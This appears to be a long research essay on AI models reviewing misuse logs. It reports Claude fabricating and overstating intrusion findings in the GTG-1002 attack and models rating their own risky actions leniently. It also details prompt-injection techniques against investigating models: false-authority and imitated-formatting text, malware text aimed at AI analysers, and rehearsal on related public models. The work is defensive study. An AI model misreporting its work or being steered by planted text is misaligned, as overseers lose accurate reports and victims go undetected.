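In the baseline condition, the researchers started a new conversation in which the user's turn contained the action and a request to rate it. In the "previous turn" condition, the action appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced an action and rated it within one response.

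Two of the tasks involved code. In one, the models wrote patches for real software problems from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and rated whether the patches were correct. The researchers tested the patches to see which worked. In the other, the researchers planted comments in the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and steered the models towards insecure patches. This is a form of prompt injection, text that a model treats as an instruction. The researchers kept only the patches that followed the comments and asked the models to rate how risky these patches were or decide whether to approve them.

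The computer-use tasks involved emails, links and system warnings. One set had 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails. In another, a model working through a company's email could leak confidential documents.

#### The effect on ratings

For the correctness task, Khullar and colleagues used a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counted as half:

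AUROC = P(working > broken) + ½ P(working = broken)

An AUROC of 1 means that the ratings separate good and bad patches perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when it appeared as the model's previous turn and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same response. When comparing a good patch with a bad one, the model rated the bad one higher about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation and 11 times in 100 in the same response. Ratings rose most for broken patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

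When a different model had written the patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the "previous turn" and "same turn" formats. A company that tests its investigating model only on other models' output could therefore miss the problem.

The planted comments had a larger effect. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented the injected instructions. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

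The bias was strongest when a model rated an action it had produced. Khullar and colleagues compared individual models and gave no separate average for models rating other models in the same family, so their results do not establish a family-wide bias. In the prepared computer-use scenarios, some models also gave lower risk ratings to actions presented as their own, even though they had not produced them.

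Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating risky code did not consistently reduce the bias. Evidence on whether longer reasoning reduces self-preference is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, while Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

#### Telling the model who wrote the text

Khullar and colleagues also showed models the same insecure patches in new conversations, with prompts that attributed the patch to the model itself, attributed it to another model, or named no author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by at most half a point on a ten-point scale across these prompts. Where the action appeared in the conversation affected ratings much more than a statement about who wrote it.

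Anthropic ran a test closer to log review for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety and abilities. Claude models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that part of the card, the bias was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It was larger for Sonnet 4.6 and larger still for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This could matter because companies may prefer small, cheap models for reading conversations in bulk, as Anthropic did in the 2024 version of Clio.

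Labels stating who produced the work have a clearer effect on subjective judgements. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose story elements from a fixed list and then rated one another's choices. Because the models wrote no text, style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, excluding two judges that gave nearly every set similar scores. But the models rated a set 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

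Deciding whether a patch works leaves less room for opinion than judging a story idea. Investigators reading a misuse log have to make both kinds of judgement, because they must identify what a command did and infer what the user intended. Leaving out the name of the abused model is an easy precaution when the investigating model does not need it.

### Three ways to read a log

Khullar and colleagues studied only short conversations and did not test misuse investigations. Even so, their experiments clearly parallel the ways an investigator could give a log to a model, and they provide the strongest evidence against continuing the log as a live session.

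#### Pasting the log into a new conversation

An investigator can open a new conversation and paste in the log as a document to examine. The abused model's turns then appear as quoted material in the investigator's message, much like the action in the baseline condition. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript into a new context for this reason. Doing so removes the main cue behind self-attribution bias, but the investigating model can still miss the same things as the abused model or prefer that model's style.

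#### Continuing the log as a live session

An investigator could instead reopen the stored conversation and ask the model whether anything in it was harmful. This is convenient and can save computation by reusing results from the earlier turns. But the abused model's actions then appear as the investigating model's own, as in the "previous turn" condition. The risk of leniency is greatest when the two are the same model. A sibling would be reading actions it did not produce. That difference removed most of the bias in the correctness task, but the computer-use scenarios suggest that some could remain.

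This can also happen by accident. Software that loads a saved log may keep the original speaker roles, so the abused model's answers appear as the investigating model's earlier turns. The investigator may think they have started a new conversation when the model's input looks like a continuation of the old one.

#### Using an agent that keeps its earlier findings

A company might review a long log with an agent, a model that works in steps and carries its findings forward. The agent can read the attacker's exchanges as outside material, but its own conclusions remain in its earlier turns. If it labelled the first hundred exchanges harmless, it might be slow to change that verdict when a later exchange reveals an attack. This is plausible, but Khullar and colleagues did not test it.

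*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that were reported. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not reliably worse, but a second review in the same session, with the first one visible, scored 21.7%. The experiment was small, and the repeated and fresh reviews used different languages, so the visible earlier review may not explain the whole gap between those two scores.

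This risk would exist even if the agent and the abused model came from different companies, because the agent would still be rereading its own conclusions. Starting afresh at every step would avoid the risk but hide the connections between exchanges that can reveal an attack. A possible compromise, which these studies did not test, is to carry forward the commands, times and accounts but leave out the agent's earlier verdicts.

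## Mistakes in summaries, translations and labels

An investigating model can misreport a log even when nobody is trying to deceive it. It may exaggerate an ordinary conversation, repeat a false boast as fact, mistranslate a slang term or leave out a crucial detail. Any language model can make these mistakes, so a shared family matters mainly when a second model checks the first one's work, since a related model may miss the same mistake.

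### Questions that presuppose a problem

In August 2026 Anthropic published guidance for outside researchers on how to read the output of Insights, the tool formerly called Clio. The weaknesses it describes could also affect a search for misuse. Claude answers a fixed question about every conversation, even when the conversation offers no basis for an answer. In Anthropic's invented example, the question is about the user's attitude to running. If the user only asked for book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they dislike running because they prefer sitting still.

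This is more harmful when the question asks for a fault. If a researcher asks for a critique of a conversation in which the assistant behaved well, Claude will find something to criticize, however small, and state it plainly. If the question doesn't allow the answer "no issues", Claude will therefore label every conversation with some problem. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or using a separate classifier to select conversations first. If a classifier selects the conversations, Claude never sees the ones it missed.

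Cluster descriptions also tend to "assume the worst", as Anthropic puts it. One cause is the prompt, which states that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred" and tells Claude not to hesitate to name harmful topics. These instructions help reveal real harms but also produce more false alarms. The other cause is Claude's tendency to name an issue when asked to characterize harms. The language can grow stronger when a later step combines many such judgements into one description. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging may become "overconfidence". The prompt is easy to rewrite, but other Claude models may share the tendency.

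Anthropic's best-known accuracy figure for the tool comes from the original 2024 paper. Staff checked the tool by hand and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster. Those clusters described the topics of conversations. The paper did not validate the tool on questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and Anthropic warns against citing the figure for them. The figure also does not cover whether a user meant harm, which is harder to judge than what a conversation was about.

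Cluster sizes need similar caution. Two runs on the same data produce different groupings, and small variations in Claude's wording can split one activity across several clusters. If a phishing cluster doubles in size, the cause may be a change in wording rather than more phishing. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting.

A poorly phrased question can also place conversations in categories that misrepresent them, as Anthropic (2026) explains in the announcement that accompanied the guidance. Researchers have trouble catching these errors because they cannot read the conversations. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude data, which contains less casual and creative use than WildChat.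 Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that the phrasing had distorted them.

Staff who investigate misuse have an advantage here, because they can open the conversations in a suspicious cluster and discover a false alarm.

### False alarms and missed misuse from one pipeline

A tool that exaggerates harm can still miss misuse, because it can exaggerate only the harm that reaches it. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics. If someone spends an hour on a school website and then asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, the conversation could end up in a cluster about web design. The same pipeline could list a tenant's question about a lease under "uncredentialed legal advice". When Anthropic checked Clio's summaries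 in 2024, those that left out part of a long conversation usually kept the more harmful requests, so the risk of missing misuse is greatest when the harm is not obvious.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations are malicious, and the summaries of three of them omit the malicious part. The labelling step flags the other seven, along with 99 of the 990 ordinary conversations. Reviewers receive 106 flags, of which seven are correct. Lowering the threshold for flagging would add false alarms without recovering the three missed conversations.

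*Lost in Translation* (Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) reports both false positives and missed cases when GPT-4 labelled posts from Spanish and German cybercrime forums by type of crime. GPT-4 found identity theft in 162 to 183 posts, depending on the set-up, while human annotators found it in 61, because GPT-4 extended the category to include activities such as fake marriages and anonymous parcel collection. Yet it almost never recognized spam. In one set of 438 misclassified posts, 240 concerned bots or malware, and GPT-4 labelled 223 of these as none of the listed crimes.

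Some of the identity theft labels were debatable, since the human annotators had also disagreed about roughly a third of the extra posts. The errors still carried over when Mischinger and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on GPT-4's labels. Its F1 score was 0.24 lower for Spanish posts and 0.04 lower for German ones than when it was trained on human labels. Newer models may label more accurately than GPT-4, but a classifier trained on a model's labels will still tend to learn that model's mistakes.

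### Claims inside the log

A summary can report a log accurately and still be wrong if the log contains false claims. Anthropic found that during the GTG-1002 attack, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check its results before relying on them.

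The notes that Claude kept for the attackers are a convenient starting point for a summary, but they overstate the damage, and an investigating model that repeats them will do the same.

An intrusion is claimed when a person or model states in the log that it succeeded, and confirmed when other evidence shows that the attacker got in. A note that a password works is only a claim. The evidence is much stronger if the log also contains the server's reply to the login, followed by internal records, because the reply came from the victim's system and not from Claude. The victim's login records can then confirm the intrusion from outside the log. Anthropic did not explain how it validated the handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets.

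An investigating model should therefore keep tool output separate from the abused model's account of it. This precaution is necessary whichever company made the investigating model. A Claude model might find another Claude model's confident notes especially convincing, but the studies of self-preference did not test invented findings of this kind.

#### Checking a user's status reports

People exaggerate too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics. The material OpenAI later found online did not appear to come from its models, so the logs contained descriptions of the campaigns but little of their output. OpenAI compared these descriptions with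 public evidence.

| Claim in the user's prompts | Public evidence that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A hashtag campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | The hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025 |
| False reports that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A Voice of America report from 2023, and an X account that posted an obituary that August |
| A website that published dissidents' personal information, called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A website with exactly that name in its logo, which OpenAI had already linked to a Chinese operation |
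| Fake Bluesky accounts posing as dissidents | Five accounts that imitated the dissident Hui Bo, all created on the same day |

OpenAI could only partly verify other claims. The user wrote that thousands of false complaints had led X to restrict Hui Bo's account. X had restricted the account, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. Nor could it confirm that the user's colleagues had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Some claims concerned offline events, such as operators disguising themselves as United States immigration officials, and OpenAI could not verify these by searching online.

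Evidence that a campaign existed did not show that it worked. The YouTube videos with the Takaichi hashtag had single-digit view counts. The user reported that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of that campaign. A careful summary would record each tactic as claimed, supported or confirmed, and treat its effect separately.

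### Translation

These comparisons depended on the original wording. OpenAI could match the website because its logo used the same Chinese name as the prompt. A second version of the Takaichi hashtag later appeared, with the same meaning in more idiomatic Japanese. One YouTube channel used both versions, which suggested that the same operators had revised the hashtag. An English summary that translated both as "right-wing symbiont" would hide the revision and leave investigators without the original hashtags to search for.

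A bad translation can also change the investigating model's conclusion. Suppose a user asks a model in Russian to write an advertisement for *probiv* by telephone number. The word literally means "breaking through", but in criminal slang it means looking up people's private records, often with the help of corrupt insiders. If the investigating model translates the request as "an advertisement for a number verification service", it will label the exchange as ordinary marketing. With the correct translation, "an advertisement for illegal searches of private records", it would flag the user. Conversely, players of tank games use *probiv* for a shell's ability to pierce armour, so a model that always translates the word in its criminal sense could wrongly flag a gamer.

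For widely spoken languages, translation may cause fewer errors than judging intent. Mischinger and colleagues asked native speakers with expertise in cybercrime to compare four translation systems on forum posts in Arabic, German, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. GPT-4 was the most reliable, though none handled slang consistently. One researcher then labelled 300 translated posts from each of the Spanish and German sets, and agreed with native-speaking annotators 93% of the time. Most disagreements came from uncertainty about the writer's intent, such as when a post asked for help with a tool that could later be used for hacking.

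Asking a model to check translations did not work well in one comparison. Human experts ranked GPT-4's translation first 22 times, while GPT-4 ranked its own translation first 36 times for the same posts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from a different company, also favoured GPT-4's translations, ranking them first 30 times, so self-preference can explain only part of the difference.

#### Less-resourced languages

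Models' translations can be much worse in languages for which they have seen less text. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by translating texts through several languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged a quality score of 91.0 for well-resourced languages but 75.4 for African and South American ones. The next-best model on those African and South American languages, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 43.7. This test is harsher than log review because errors can build up over several translations and the model must write in the less-resourced languages.

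Investigators usually need translations into a language such as English, which is the easier direction. In the human ratings reported by *Omnilingual MT* (2026), the strongest existing systems scored 2.69 when translating from less-resourced into better-resourced languages and 1.61 in the opposite direction. They scored 3.45 between two better-resourced languages.

The type of text also matters. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that four leading models preserved the meaning of medical documents equally well in high- and low-resource languages. Formal medical writing has little of the slang and misspelling common in criminals' messages, so this result may apply better to an operation's official reports than to its chats.

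An investigating model may also skip translation and answer questions about the original text. da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, asked five models the same questions about the same articles, changing only the language of the article. The models always answered in English, so the test did not penalize poor writing in other languages. The gap is the difference between two average scores:

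gap = average score with English articles − average score with articles in another language

Each score measured how much an answer's words overlapped with those of a reference answer. Across 16 languages, the gap was 0.078, about 17% of the English score. It was 0.061 even for Portuguese, which is well resourced, so the average additional loss in the other languages was only 0.016. Languages with fewer resources generally had larger gaps, but Swahili had a smaller one than Portuguese. The largest losses came from finding and reorganizing information stated directly in the article, which is much of the work of summarizing a log.

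### Judging harm across languages

Recognizing harm is harder than understanding a text, especially when harmless and harmful messages look alike. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems on hate speech in eleven languages. The hateful messages contained no slurs or explicit insults, while the harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it.

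The best systems, PolyGuard and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, did fairly well in nine of the languages, each with an average AUROC of 0.81. A smaller Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65. But both larger models scored only 0.59 in Arabic, and 0.54 in Hindi written with Latin letters, which is close to chance. The messages were readable, since individual native speakers told the two kinds apart with an accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

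In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless messages, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, more than in any language except Hindi. In Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 77.1% of the hateful messages, its highest rate in any language, but flagged only 19.9% of the harmless ones, its lowest. A company that counted only false alarms would conclude that Qwen3Guard worked best in Hindi.

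Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the hate speech test fell outside these systems' intended task, which is judging requests to chatbots. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found a similar weakness with prompts written for chatbots. The researchers trained a probe on English prompts to detect harmfulness from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied it to other languages. When the probe had to distinguish harmful prompts from plainly harmless ones, its AUROC was 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. When the harmless prompts were ones that only sounded dangerous, its AUROC fell to 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, but hardly changed in French, from 1.000 to 0.993.

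An easy test can miss a model's mistakes. When Anthropic tested Clio on invented conversations in 2024, the tool identified the topic correctly more than 92% of the time in each of 15 languages, including Arabic and Hindi. But those conversations were harmless and written by Claude, so the result does not establish how well Claude would distinguish a security researcher from a thief in the same languages.

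#### Slang and coded speech

Criminals' messages can be hard to understand even in English. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026), Okatsu, Takada and colleagues selected 100 difficult messages from cybercrime-related groups on Discord, a chat platform. They asked two open-weight OpenAI models to explain each message, and human evaluators compared the explanations with interpretations that a security expert had reviewed.

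| Reader | Material available | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | The message alone | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | The message with 20 messages before and 20 after | 58 | 23 | 19 |
| People (average) | The same 41 messages | 5.3 | 13.3 | 81.3 |
| People (average) | The full channel history, web searches and a language model | 62.7 | 24.7 | 12.6 |

The model did much better than the graduate students when both had only the nearby messages. The students improved greatly once they could look things up, but the comparison then favoured them because they had also agreed on the reference interpretations. The messages were unusually difficult, so these are not error rates for ordinary logs.

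The models did worst when a coded phrase also made sense literally. In one message, "cheese pizza" was a coded reference to child sexual abuse material, but the model explained it as a video about pizza. The models had less trouble with odd spellings such as "m3th0d". A summary based on a literal reading is fluent and plausible, so a reviewer can't tell from the summary alone that it is wrong. Confidence scores are little help, because the students were almost as confident in their wrong interpretations (75.8 out of 100 on average) as in their correct ones (78.5).

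If a code is too new or too local to appear in the training data, a model from another family may also take it literally, as the abused model did. Giving the investigating model the rest of the account and a current glossary could help more than switching to a different family.

### Summaries of summaries

A long case may contain more text than a model can read at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic handles this when it monitors customers who let Claude operate a computer. Claude first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. Claude then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on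 the overall pattern. The report includes citations to representative interactions and a harm rating, which determines whether a person reviews the case.

The method can reveal harms that no single interaction shows. For example, a request to click a button could be part of a website test or a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The monitoring system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically listed such attempts.

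Staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these summaries, so the investigating model and the abused model could again be the same. The results are still encouraging because people, not Claude, checked the summaries. The quality of the second-level reports was harder to measure because they contain broader inferences, though Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice.

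If a first-level summary omits something, the second level can't recover it, because it reads only the summaries. Suppose a user has permission to test one company's network but also breaks into a competitor's. If the first summary records "tested a login page" without saying whose page it was, the report will describe authorized testing and give it a low harm rating. A reviewer can use the citations to check what the report contains, but not to find what it omits. In the procedure Sumers and colleagues describe, reviewers opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others only after agreeing that the report indicated a possible violation.

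The chance that a decisive detail leads to a human review is the product of the chances at each step:

P = s × u × f

Here s is the chance that the first summary keeps the detail, u is the chance that the report then includes it, and f is the chance that the resulting harm rating is high enough for review. If s is 0.98, a rough figure based on the completeness check, and u and f are each 0.95, an invented figure, then P = 0.88. The three steps together would lose about 12% of such details, even though each is fairly reliable.

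Repeated misuse is easier to catch if the omissions are random. If the user broke into the competitor's network twenty times, at least one summary would probably name the competitor. But a model that treats company names as unimportant, or follows an instruction to leave out identifying details, may omit the name every time. Using a stronger or unrelated model for the second level would not recover the name unless that model also read the original interactions.

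## When the adversary's text misleads the investigating model

The adversary writes much of a misuse log, and some of that text can change how the investigating model reads the rest. The clearest case is prompt injection, in which the model treats the text as an instruction. A model that would normally recognize an attack may then label it harmless or leave it out of a summary.

An adversary's text can mislead any language model that reads it. Using an investigating model from the same family as the abused one may make this easier, because the adversary can practise on a similar public model and because text that worked on the abused model may also work on the investigating one.

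### Why a model can mistake evidence for instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A programmer can fix a database command in advance and send the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains that language models have no such separation. The investigator's instructions and the log reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. David C argues that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should design systems that can tolerate the remaining risk.

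Developers label the parts of the sequence, for example as the user's request, the output of a tool or the model's own reasoning. Training teaches models to follow the user and to treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these labels. They put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations which label a passage had. They then labelled user-written messages as tool output. In four open-weight models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

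The style of the text therefore mattered more than its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% for the planted commands that the probes scored as least like the user's text to 70% for those scored as most like it. In another experiment, planted text that resembled the model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, and rewriting the same argument in a different style reduced that to 10%.

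Misuse logs are a severe case because they consist largely of instructions to a language model, which in most other documents would be out of place and might serve as a warning. The investigating model has to read hundreds of requests without acting on any of them, and a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would remove the evidence. The adversary can plant text without breaking in, since the company stores whatever the adversary types or uploads. The abused model's answers may also contain the adversary's text, because a user can ask a model to repeat or write almost anything.

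### Text for the abused model and text for the investigator

Adversaries write most of the misleading text in a log to get the abused model to help them. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards, and the GTG-1002 operators' claim to be security testers. This text can also mislead an investigating model, even though the adversary did not write it for an investigator. The model may believe the cover story, or start answering the request instead of analysing it.

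This accidental effect could be common, because the exchanges in which the abused model helped often contain the cover stories that worked. But the investigating model has a different task, so a cover story that got the abused model to write malicious code won't necessarily get the investigating model to describe that code as harmless. Later exchanges may also contradict the cover story.

An adversary who expects a model to review the log can also plant text in it for that model. The adversary may want the model to label an attack harmless, leave it out of a summary, or refuse to continue investigating. Causing a refusal involves other mechanisms and defences. Planting text is risky because innocent users rarely address a hidden reviewer, so a person who notices the text has a strong reason to look more closely.

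A company could measure the accidental effect by removing the cover story from logs of past cases and checking whether the investigating model's verdict changes. To measure the effect of planted text, the company would have to add such text deliberately.

### An experiment with planted text in security logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), Pandey and Bhujang planted text in security logs. They used gpt-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model. The logs were synthetic records of network events such as web requests and login attempts, not chatbot conversations.

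Pandey and Bhujang asked the model to label each record, summarize it or recommend a response. They combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence. Each of the 48 combinations used 200 records, and only the 120 malicious ones contained planted text. An attack on a label succeeded if the model called the record harmless. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation. An attack on a summary succeeded if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or reached a harmless conclusion that the record contradicted.

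Most of the successful attacks used planted text that either made false claims of authority or imitated the formatting of trusted material. The table gives the percentage of malicious records on which these two kinds of text succeeded. The last row averages all four kinds of text across the three tasks.

| Planted text and task | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and fixed outputs |
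|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, label | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| False authority, summary | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| False authority, recommendation | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Imitated formatting, label | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Imitated formatting, summary | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Imitated formatting, recommendation | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |
| Average of all attacks | 26.6 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.8 |

Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label and corrupted at most 15% of summaries. Commands disguised as encoded text failed in every combination. The records containing the disguised commands were malicious too, and the model did not overlook those attacks, so its high failure rates elsewhere probably came from the planted text rather than a general inability to recognize attacks.

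#### Why summaries were the weakest task

The model makes one decision when it labels a record, but when it summarizes one, it also has to decide which details matter enough to include and how certain to sound. Planted text can influence each of these choices. In one example, the model described an obvious attack on a database as routine application traffic.

The damage was often hard to detect automatically. With imitated formatting and no defences, 96% of summaries were corrupted, but almost none explicitly labelled the record harmless, so a program that searched for that label would have missed nearly all the corrupted summaries.

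Part of the difference between tasks may come from the scoring, since a summary could fail in several ways and a label in only one. But summaries also have more ways to fail in practice. In a tool such as Clio, a corrupted summary could put a malicious conversation in a harmless cluster.

#### What each defence did

The first defence was to mark each field of the record and tell the model that the contents were untrusted data. This reduced the success rate of false authority claims on labels from 68% to 15%. It was much less effective for summaries when the planted text imitated formatting, perhaps because such text can obscure the boundaries the marks are supposed to show.

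The keyword filter replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them. Combining it with marked fields protected summaries best against imitated formatting, although 27% were still corrupted. But in a misuse log, those phrases may be the evidence investigators need. David C also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

With fixed outputs, the model had to answer in one of a few prepared forms. This kept the attacker's wording out of the answer, but the model still read the planted text first and could choose the wrong form. False authority claims changed 33% of labels under this defence, more than twice as many as with marked fields alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restricted choice pushed more decisions towards "harmless", but they did not test this explanation. They also did not try combining fixed outputs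 with the keyword filter, which might have worked better than either alone.

The margins of error for the main results were about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The exact rates may not apply to newer models. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, which predicted that crude commands would change 92% of labels without defences, but the actual figure was zero. Real conversations could be harder to defend than these records, because an adversary can write much more in them than in a short field.

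### A demonstration on a real product

*The Trifecta*, from the security company Tenable, shows that planted text can also affect a commercial log tool. Tenable's researchers sent a request containing planted text to a cloud service they had set up as a mock victim. When they asked Google's Gemini Cloud Assist to explain the resulting log entry, its summary included the attacker's message and a phishing link. The interface hid the planted text unless the user expanded the details.

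An attacker would not have needed an account on the victim's system, because the service recorded requests from anyone. In response, Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries. This prevents one kind of harm, but a summary without a link could still be misleading.

### Limiting what planted text can do

Since no filter or warning is reliable, David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement. A model that processes an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider. In a misuse investigation, the model that reads a log should therefore be unable to close the case, alter the record or open other users' logs. Blocking access to other users' logs also limits the damage from planted conversations designed to expose private data.

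Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support a harmless verdict. If the only support for "authorized security test" is the user's own statement, the citation makes this obvious. They would also bar the model from recommending inaction unless software can check the supporting evidence.

Another approach is to show the model less of the adversary's text. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, in which a model sees a few sample lines and writes a program to search the whole log. The program runs without network access. Text planted elsewhere in the log never reaches the model that writes the program, though text in the sample still could. The paper suggests further precautions for untrusted logs, such as removing suspicious content from the sample, having a person review the program, or generating several programs and comparing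 their results.

This works best for facts that a program can extract, such as times, addresses and tool calls. It could have counted the thousands of requests in the GTG-1002 case without exposing a model to the operators' cover story. It would be much less useful for working out what someone meant in an ordinary conversation.

A company that controls its investigating model could also use the model's activations to look for injections. Ye and colleagues suggest comparing each passage's label with the role that a probe detects. A passage would deserve attention if it were labelled as log material but the model represented it as an instruction from the investigator. They propose this for future research and have not tested it as a defence.

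### Planted text in real malware

Malware authors have already tried to mislead models that analyse their programs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet, a malware sample uploaded anonymously to the scanning service VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program seemed unfinished, and it contained text intended to make a model report that it had found no malware. The attempt failed against both models Check Point tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued their analysis. Check Point still expected such attempts to become more common and more sophisticated.

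A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a more elaborate example, a program that steals passwords and browser data from Mac computers and gives its operator remote control. The program also contains text intended to make an AI analysis tool abandon, cut short or refuse its work. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the malware is part of a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. It reports no test of the planted text against a model, so nobody has shown publicly that the text works.

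Apple's malware scanner, XProtect, identified the Gaslight file by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The meaning of any planted text cannot affect the result of such a check, although changing the file would change its hash.

By October 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) was describing "AI-analysis evasion" as a set of real-world techniques that malware authors were developing. These examples all involve malware, not logs of conversations with a model, but they show that some attackers now expect a model to examine what they leave behind.

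### What a shared family adds

#### Rehearsing against a related model

An adversary who plants text to mislead an investigator usually gets no direct feedback, because the investigation is private. They may learn only whether the company bans the account. But they can test the text on a public model from the same family by asking it to review a draft log, then revising the text until the model gives the verdict they want. If the company investigates with one of its public models, the adversary may be testing on the same model that will review the real log.

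*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tests attacks meant to make AI agents take unauthorized actions, such as sending an email, and gives some idea of how much feedback from the target model helps the attacker. An automated method that revised its text according to GPT-5's responses succeeded in about 5% of trials, and worked at least once on up to 30% of the combinations of task and attack. Text developed on small open-weight models and used unchanged on GPT-5 succeeded in less than 1% of trials. This comparison exaggerates the value of feedback because the two results came from different attack methods.

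Practice was also less useful when the final task was unfamiliar. Hofer and colleagues developed text against GPT-5 on three kinds of task, but it never succeeded on a fourth. An adversary who guesses wrong about the investigator's instructions might fail in the same way, so companies have a reason to keep their prompts and choice of model private and to change them periodically.

Using the same model family matters here mainly because the company's own model is the obvious one for an adversary to practise misleading. An adversary who knew that the company used an unrelated public model could practise on that instead. Practising on the company's service is also riskier for the adversary than practising on an open-weight model at home, because the failed attempts go into logs that the company can search.

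#### Reusing text that worked on the abused model

Researchers have measured how often an attack developed on one model works on others, and some results suggest that it works much more often on models from the same family. Hofer and colleagues took text that had worked on the small model Qwen3-4B and tried it on seven other models. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports a similar test with jailbreaks developed on Qwen2.5-7B. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), by contrast, attacks developed on Llama 3.1 worked better on Qwen models than on Llama models.

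| Model used to develop the text | Success on related models | Success on unrelated models |
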